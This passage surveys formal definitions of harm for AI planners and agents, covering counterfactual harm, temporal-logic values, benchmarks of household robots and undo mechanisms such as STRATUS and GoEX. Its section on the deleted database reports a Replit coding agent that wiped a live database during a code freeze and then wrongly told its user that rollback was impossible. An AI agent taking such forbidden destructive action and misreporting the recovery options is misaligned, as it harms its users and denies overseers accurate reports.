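The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because of Halpern's definition of actual causation. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we switch to the alternative action and see whether the outcome changes, but we may also hold other variables at their actual values. The cause must contain no superfluous parts. Philosophers introduced such definitions to handle cases with a backup cause. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, he would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack is the cause. By the same method, the SS officer whose colleague would have taken his place does harm the prisoner, though the do-no-harm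 principle fails to count this as harm.

In Beckers and colleagues' leading example, Bob is the driver of a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car with eight seconds to spare. He would need ten seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly, whereas a collision would have injured him badly. Let the utilities be 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the collision, with a default utility of 1.

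Bob is below the default, so H1 holds. For H2, we imagine that the car hadn't steered into the fence, but assume that it still didn't hit the other car. Bob would then have been unhurt, so H2 holds and the car harmed him. If we drop that assumption, he would have hit the other car, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. But Bob says he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, H3 holds for that option and the harm is strict.

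### The reopened wound under both definitions

In the one-wound model an open wound is worth −1 and a closed one 0. If the machine treats the patient and then cuts her, Richens and colleagues' formula gives different answers for different defaults:

- doing nothing throughout: max(0, −1 − (−1)) = 0
- treating her and then stopping: max(0, 0 − (−1)) = 1

The second result is the same if we judge the cut alone, taking the closed wound as the circumstances and doing nothing as the default.

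Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the cut does no harm if the default is "wounded", because an open wound isn't below that level and H1 fails. If the default is "healthy", H1 holds, and the cut harms the patient because she would have been healthy without it.

If the default is "healthy", the whole plan can count as harmful even compared with doing nothing. Suppose the model has a variable for the state of the wound after the first step. We may hold that variable at its actual value, closed, while replacing the plan with doing nothing. There is then no cut, and the wound stays closed to the end. If the model has no such variable, and the only two options in it are to treat and then cut or to do nothing, the plan does no harm.

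Richens and colleagues think that holding variables fixed in this way leads us to say that innocent people did harm. They imagine an officer who doesn't rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed the first sniper's failure to fire, we can conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. This objection is weaker in the machine's case, because the machine could have produced the imagined combination, a closed wound and no cut, just by stopping after the treatment.

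The table below shows the verdict on each of the six plans under each definition. The first of the two middle columns applies the default action to the whole plan and its final state, and the second applies it to each step in turn.

| Test plan | Default action: nothing throughout | Default action: nothing at each step | Default utility: wounded | Default utility: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated wound | no harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
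| Unrepaired cut | harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Repaired cut | no harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Reopened wound | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Unpreventable wound | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Preventable wound | no harm | no harm | no harm | harm |

The last column matches the Asimovian principle, and the step-by-step column matches the stepwise inaction baseline for learning agents. If the default is "wounded", even cutting a healthy person counts as harmless, so nobody could sensibly use that default for all six patients.

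### Who chooses the default

Both groups leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. Richens and colleagues say that it "falls to the practitioner", much as a researcher running a drug trial chooses what to compare the drug with. Their examples suggest that duties and expectations should guide the choice. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment does harm because the default is to give it, whereas the default for a bystander with no duty of care is no treatment, so leaving the patient untreated does no harm.

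Beckers and colleagues also decline to give a general rule for choosing the default. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, but in much of Europe the same customer does no harm. They regard this flexibility as a strength. For example, when people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life, under this definition they are disagreeing about which default to use.

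Each group objects to the other's kind of default. Beckers and colleagues argue that a default action can never count as harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that we can compare the drug with no treatment to find out what the drug did. But in *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They prefer a default of being cured, under which the two treatments for the deadly disease harm 16% and 20% of patients. The 16% are patients who die after the first treatment but would have survived with the second.

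Beckers and colleagues let the default utility depend on the context, meaning the background conditions that the model takes as given. A plan that leaves the patient's wound untreated and a plan that heals the wound and then reopens it have the same context, a patient who is already bleeding, and they end the same way. If the default utility depends only on that context, either both plans count as harmful or neither does. To count only the second as harmful using a default utility, we have to treat the healing as part of the context and judge the cut separately. A definition that uses a default action instead can avoid this problem.

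An example in *Quantifying Harm* gives some support for moving the default as a patient's condition changes. A drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore her to 1 but might kill her. If she regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1, and surgery does less expected harm as long as the risk of death is below one half. If she has taken the drug for years and is used to it, the default is 0.5, and staying on the drug does no harm. By this reasoning, there is a strong case for setting the default to "healthy" for a patient whose wound has been closed for a year. The case is less clear after only a minute, because she may not yet be used to being healthy.

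### Counting harm at every step

Richens and colleagues' main definition covers a single action, but in an appendix they sketch a version for reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent compares its reward with the reward the default action would have given in the same state. In the reopened-wound example, the treatment does no harm and the cut does 1 unit, because the comparison for the cut starts from the healed patient.

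Li, Wu and Shi (2026) develop a similar method in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalising an action by the probability that it gives a patient a worse outcome than a reference action would have given. In their example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication produces a total of 29 and reduces the rate of harm to a quarter.

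In both methods, the harm term covers only the immediate outcome, so it misses delayed harm, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues' inaction rollouts should solve the problem here too.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, instead compares whole sequences of actions. It simulates a new sequence and a reference sequence in the same situation, with the same friction, weights and disturbances, and estimates the probability that switching to the new one makes things worse. For the reopened wound, the result again depends on the choice of baseline, which here is the reference sequence.

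*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) includes a kind of responsibility for whoever removes the last possibility of a harmless outcome. This test needs no default. If a nurse heals the patient and the machine then cuts the patient, the machine is responsible. But a machine that misses its only chance to treat the patient is responsible in the same way, so the test assigns responsibility for neglect as well as relapse.

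### Three treatments in a circle

So far each comparison has involved one plan and one alternative. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show what can go wrong with three options. They invent a tuberculosis trial with six possible outcomes, numbered from worst to best: death (1), tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2), tuberculosis that resists weak ones (3), latent tuberculosis (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without side effects (6).

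Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with the most resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with the less resistant form. A trial can't reveal how the same patient would have fared under each treatment, but six patients like these would fit the figures:

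| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(Sawant and Stensrud give this distribution in an appendix, where a misprint puts a 6 in place of the last 3 in the third row.)

Four of the six patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, four do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and four do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the treatment that helps more patients than it harms would therefore cycle through all three options. The table shows only one possible overlap between patients, but the cycle occurs whatever the overlap. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong to weak, helps between a half and two thirds of patients, and switching from weak antibiotics back to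 no treatment helps between two thirds and five sixths.

The circle arises because the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a utility and choose the treatment with the highest average utility. If the utilities are 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. On a scale where a cure is worth much more than any form of the disease, strong antibiotics average 6, weak ones 5, and no treatment about 4.2. Another reasonable scale reverses that order. Ranking treatments by their averages can't produce a circle, but the whole difficulty is then in choosing the scale.

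Richens and colleagues' penalty doesn't produce a circle either, as long as the default stays fixed, because each treatment then gets a single score. But with utilities of 1 to 6 and the patients in the table, no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics all have the same average utility. Whichever is the default, the other two each do an average harm of 4/6, so even a slight aversion to harm makes the agent choose the default.

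Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply to Sawant and Stensrud. They prove that preferences which take account of what would have happened otherwise can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that rules out circular preferences, provided they rank complete descriptions that cover both the decision and its outcome under every option. "Strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are then ranked as separate items, which removes the circle. To get a consistent ranking of the treatments themselves, Koch and colleagues fix the full list of options in advance and score every treatment against that list. This answers the charge of incoherence, but a hospital that compares each new drug only with its current one could still return to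 a drug it had already replaced.

The same problem arises without chance if the six patients are six people in one planning task and each of three plans gives one treatment to all of them. A planner that compared the plans in pairs and chose the one that left more people better off would cycle among them without settling. The do-no-harm and Asimovian principles avoid this cycle because they accept or reject plans without ranking them. A planner that must rank plans could add up the harms against one fixed baseline, or keep the list of plans fixed, as Koch and colleagues suggest.

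Fixing the list has a drawback, which Koch and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the ranking of two options reverses when a third option changes, even though nobody chooses the third. Similarly, giving a planner a new action could reverse the ranking of two old plans that don't use it. Verdicts under the Asimovian principle already shift in this way, since adding a shield to the model makes a previously unpreventable wound preventable.

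## Harm that is caused and then repaired, 2019 to 2026

If a machine cuts a healthy person and then closes the wound, no harm remains at the end, so every rule that depends only on the final state permits the plan. These rules include restore, the do-no-harm principle and the Asimovian principle, which would permit the plan even if the machine cut and healed the person a hundred times.

Benninger finds this "not very intuitive" and suggests forbidding temporary harm that the machine could have prevented. He doesn't argue the point further, and none of his test problems included such harm. One objection to the plan is that the cut hurts, even if the pain has gone by the end. Another is that the plan depends on the repair working. In the planning model *treat* always closes the wound, but a real machine might lose power straight after the cut.

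Surgery is the obvious counterexample to Benninger's change, which would forbid the incision because the surgeon could have prevented it by not operating. An operation goes through the same states as the repaired cut, but the surgeon does something useful while the wound is open, which a model with only one variable can't represent.

### A record that never clears

Lindner and colleagues suggested a permanent record of harm, which changes the model but not the rule. In the wound example, the record could be a fact called "has been wounded", worth −1 when true. Anything that opens a closed wound, whether the machine's cut or an outside event, also makes this fact true, and nothing makes it false again.

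The plan that makes the cut and then repairs it now ends with the wound closed and the record true. Without the cut, the record would be false, so the plan violates both the do-no-harm principle and dont-disturb.

The two rules still differ when an outside event causes the harm. In the unpreventable wound, the event makes the record true, but the machine has no action to leave out, so the plan passes under one rule, while the dont-disturb formula rejects it. If the machine then closes the wound with a bandage, the plan still passes under that rule, because the record would be true with or without the treatment. Under the dont-disturb formula, it has already failed before the machine can use the bandage.

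However, using the record also rules out surgery. Suppose a robot opens a patient, removes an inflamed appendix and closes the wound without leaving a scar. The do-no-harm and Asimovian principles both permit this without the record but forbid it once the record is used, because the patient would have had no wound if the robot had not operated. The Asimovian principle also forbids leaving the appendix in, so it leaves the robot no permissible option.

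A modeller could add a separate surgical action that doesn't set the record, but would then have to decide in advance which cuts count as surgery. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids harm used as a means to the goal. Nothing else in the model depends on the record, so the record never counts as a means. The principle therefore permits the operation, but it also permits a robot to break a man's leg to get past him, as long as it mends the leg afterwards.

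A single record also covers only the first injury. If an outside event has already wounded the patient, the record is true whatever the machine does, so the machine can treat her, cut her and treat her again without breaking the rule. Separate facts for "wounded at least once" and "wounded at least twice" would make the cut detectable, because "wounded at least twice" would be false without it.

The record allows the faster search that Benninger hoped for. A planner can discard an unfinished plan once it finds that the plan has avoidably set the record, because no later step will clear the record.

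### Rules about the whole history

Another approach is to test a plan's whole history, as Grandi and colleagues do. They write an agent's values in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. If w means "the wound is open", then:

- ¬w means that the wound is closed now
- Xw means that it will be open at the next step
- Fw means that it is open now or will be at some later step
- Gw means that it is open now and at every later step

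*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends the approach to several agents. Both papers contain the same misprint. They define Gφ as ¬(⊤ U φ), which means that φ is never true. The correct definition is ¬(⊤ U ¬φ), which means that φ is never false. In the 2022 paper, the hospital robot with the air horn has G¬dangerous as its most important value. Under the printed definition, this value would require the robot to be dangerous at every moment.

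With the correction, we can write three rules about the wound:

- **Never harmed:** G¬w
- **Healed by the end:** FG¬w
- **Once healed, stays healed:** G(w → G(¬w → G¬w))

The second formula requires the wound to be closed from some step onwards. Since a plan's history ends, this means the wound is closed in the last state. The third formula requires that if the wound has been open and then closes, it never opens again. The papers use the first two patterns for other values. Neither paper includes the third, but it uses only their operators.

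| Test plan | Never harmed | Healed by the end | Once healed, stays healed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated wound | fails | fails | passes |
| Unrepaired cut | fails | fails | passes |
| Repaired cut | fails | passes | passes |
| Reopened wound | fails | fails | fails |
| Unpreventable wound | fails | fails | passes |
| Preventable wound | fails | fails | passes |

The third rule is the first to reject only the plan that reopens the wound. It also helps us rank plans if we sort the values by importance, as Grandi and colleagues do. Suppose "healed by the end" comes first and "once healed, stays healed" second. If a patient is bleeding at the start, treating her and stopping satisfies both values. Leaving her untreated satisfies only the second, and treating her and then cutting her satisfies neither. Neglect therefore ranks above reopening the wound, a ranking the Asimovian principle can't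 produce.

All three formulas refer only to states, so they can't distinguish a cut from an outside event. Formulas in the 2023 version can, because they may also refer to who did what. For example, G¬do(machine, cut) forbids the machine from ever cutting, but an outside event doesn't violate it.

Grandi and colleagues illustrate this with a childcare robot that shares out toys between Adam and Beth. Each child must have at least one toy at the end, nobody may ever take a toy from someone else, and the children should finish with equal numbers. The ban on taking toys applies throughout the plan, so the robot may not take Adam's toy even if it later returns it. If there is only one toy, the robot gives it to one of the children, because having a toy ranks above equality. If equality ranked first, the robot would keep the toy.

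Temporal logic can also allow harm for a limited time. The formula G(w → (X¬w ∨ XX¬w)) requires any open wound to close within two steps. It permits a quick operation, but also a pointless cut that closes in time. A modeller could also require the removal of an appendix after every cut, but the formula couldn't check whether the removal needed the cut.

### What a history leaves out

The do-no-harm principle can't be written as a formula that depends only on states and actions. Suppose a machine cuts a healthy patient. In the first case, nobody else would have hurt her. In the second, another machine has orders to cut her if she is still unwounded after the first machine has acted. It finds her already wounded and does nothing. The states and actions are the same in both cases, so any such formula has the same value in both. But the do-no-harm principle forbids the cut in the first case and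 permits it in the second, because there the patient would have been wounded anyway.

The Asimovian principle can't be written this way either, because it gives different verdicts on the unpreventable and preventable wounds even though their histories are identical.

For one known task with a fixed number of steps, a modeller could write a long formula that lists all the permitted histories, but someone would first have to make all the comparisons to identify them.

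Leaving out these comparisons makes plans much easier to check. Grandi and colleagues prove that a program can compare two plans in polynomial time, because it needs to run each plan only once. Deciding whether a better plan exists is still PSPACE-complete.

The 2023 paper brings the comparisons back in a separate definition of blame. An agent is "passively" blameworthy for violating a value if it could have satisfied the value by choosing another plan while the other agents kept theirs. It is "actively" blameworthy if its plan makes it impossible for the other agents to satisfy a value that all of them together could have satisfied.

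If there is only one agent and the value is "healed by the end", passive blame amounts to the Asimovian principle with a limit on plan length. If the value is "never harmed", the machine is to blame for the repaired cut and the preventable wound but not for the unpreventable wound. It is also not to blame for leaving an old wound untreated, because no plan could have changed the starting state. Checking for blame is PSPACE-complete, as is checking the Asimovian principle.

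### Wiping the plate before or after

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models that work with images and text deal with hazards at the right moment when they control a simulated household robot. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 hazards. The robot has to deal with 24.2% of them before a risky step, for example by wiping a stained plate before putting an apple on it, and with the other 75.8% afterwards, for example by turning off the stove after cooking.

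The first kind resembles a temporal rule about actions, G(do(robot, place apple) → plate clean). The second is closer to "healed by the end", since the stove may be on for a while as long as the robot turns it off. As in surgery, the temporary hazard is necessary, because the robot can't cook without it.

Lu and colleagues argue that checking the final state is unreliable. If a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate, the plan passes because the plate ends up clean. But the harm may last, because the apple has already touched the stain. A permanent record of that contact would allow even a final-state check to catch the mistake.

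These were some of the results when the prompt included only a general reminder to consider safety:

| Model | Task completed | Task completed safely | Hazards handled before the risky step | Hazards handled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |

The last two columns show that all three models were far better at repairing harm they had caused than at taking precautions against it. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

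Lu and colleagues think the main problem was that models didn't notice the hazards. A model can work out from its own past actions that the stove is on, but it has to see a stain to know it is there. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o completed 67.5% of tasks safely, twice as many as without the list. Asking models to list possible hazards first had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt with 62.9% of hazards before the risky step, up from 30.3%, but GPT-4o completed 53.8% of tasks, down from 81.3%.

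The simulator shares a limitation with Weld and Etzioni's theory, in that only the robot changes anything. A later paper, *EMBGuard* (2026), uses only the hazards that the robot must deal with before acting, which leaves 59 tasks. It tests whether a model can tell if the next action is safe in the current state, so a later repair doesn't count.

### Acting first and undoing later

Software agents can often reverse their mistakes, and some designers rely on this. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose letting an agent act first, then having a person check the result and undo it if necessary. They argue that results are often easier to judge than proposed code, and compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

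The system offers two ways to undo a change to a database. With *reversal*, the change takes effect at once, and a language model writes a command that would reverse it. The system can first test the original command and its reversal on a small mock database. With *versioning*, the database holds the change back until the user approves it, and returns to its previous state if the user does not.

Reversal resembles the repaired cut, because other people may act on wrong data before the change is reversed. It is the faster option because they can keep using the database throughout. Versioning cancels the change before it takes effect for anyone else. It also guarantees a correct undo, which a command written by a language model does not.

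Both options work like restore, except that the user decides which changes may stay. For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues limit the possible damage instead. An agent that has to send a Slack message, for instance, gets the user's credentials for Slack but not for the bank.

### The no-regression rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, build undo into a group of agents that repair failures in cloud computing systems without human help. They measure how bad a state s is by its severity:

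μ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service guarantees and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

An agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. It records the current state, runs the batch and measures the severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate agent undoes them in reverse order. Chen and colleagues call this "Transactional No-Regression" and illustrate it with repairs like these:

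| Repair | Severity along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | changes stay, severity 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | changes stay, severity 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | changes undone, severity 15 |

They prove that the other agents never see severity rise above what it was when the failure was detected. The increase to 18 is "hidden" because no other agent sees the system in the middle of a batch, though customers might well notice it.

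Like restore, the rule permits temporary harm and compares the end of a batch with its start. But it adds up all the problems, so clearing several alerts can offset breaking a service guarantee, which the do-no-harm principle wouldn't allow. Comparing with the start also has the usual flaw of counting changes the agents didn't cause. If a failure spreads by itself during a batch, the severity may rise and the agents may undo a useful repair.

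The plan that treats the wound and then cuts it open again passes if both steps are in the same batch, because the wound is as severe at the end as at the start. If the steps are in separate batches, the system keeps the treatment and undoes the cut. As with the 1994 formulas, the verdict depends on how the work is divided.

The safeguard can also bring back a harm. Suppose an agent repairs a broken login page and then, in the same batch, takes down the payment system. The severity is now higher, so the system undoes both changes, which breaks the login page again. The do-no-harm principle would reject this sequence, because the login page would still work if the system had kept the repair and undone only the later mistake.

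Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo. This is close to what the do-no-harm principle requires, and it has the same computational problem, since a batch of 20 changes has about a million possible subsets.

All of this requires a working undo, so STRATUS blocks any action it can't reverse or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, much as Weld and Etzioni's softbot copied files to tape before deleting them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is still hard to achieve, especially when a change affects outside systems.

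Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. They credit much of this improvement to STRATUS's ability to try a repair, undo it and try another.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database had thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent told its user, investor Jason Lemkin, that it could not roll back the deletion. He then recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

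The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent had said that no such feature existed, and Lemkin thought it had either made that up or didn't know about the rollback.

The code freeze was much like a dont-disturb rule, and the agent broke it as soon as it deleted the data. But the agent's actions would satisfy Restore once the data was back. They would also satisfy the do-no-harm principle if the model included Lemkin's recovery of the data as an outside event, even though the agent did nothing to repair the damage. A permanent record of the deletion would still count against the agent.

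Replit's response combined prevention with repair. According to Fortune, the company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### When nothing can restore the old state

Undo has since become a commercial product. IT Brew (2026) reports that the software company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review published in November, recommends safety rules that let people roll back agents' actions, and cites STRATUS as its evidence.

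Rubrik's head of AI warned that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo. For processes with many steps, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses the *saga*, a database technique from 1987. If a step fails, the system runs a compensating action for each earlier step, starting with the most recent, and then makes a new plan. It also tests plans in advance to make sure the compensating actions have no side effects of their own.

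Compensation may not bring back the original state. If an agent pays the wrong supplier and gets a refund, the refund restores the balance, but the account now shows two extra transactions. If the account holder's rent payment bounced in the meantime, they may also owe a late fee, which the refund doesn't cover.
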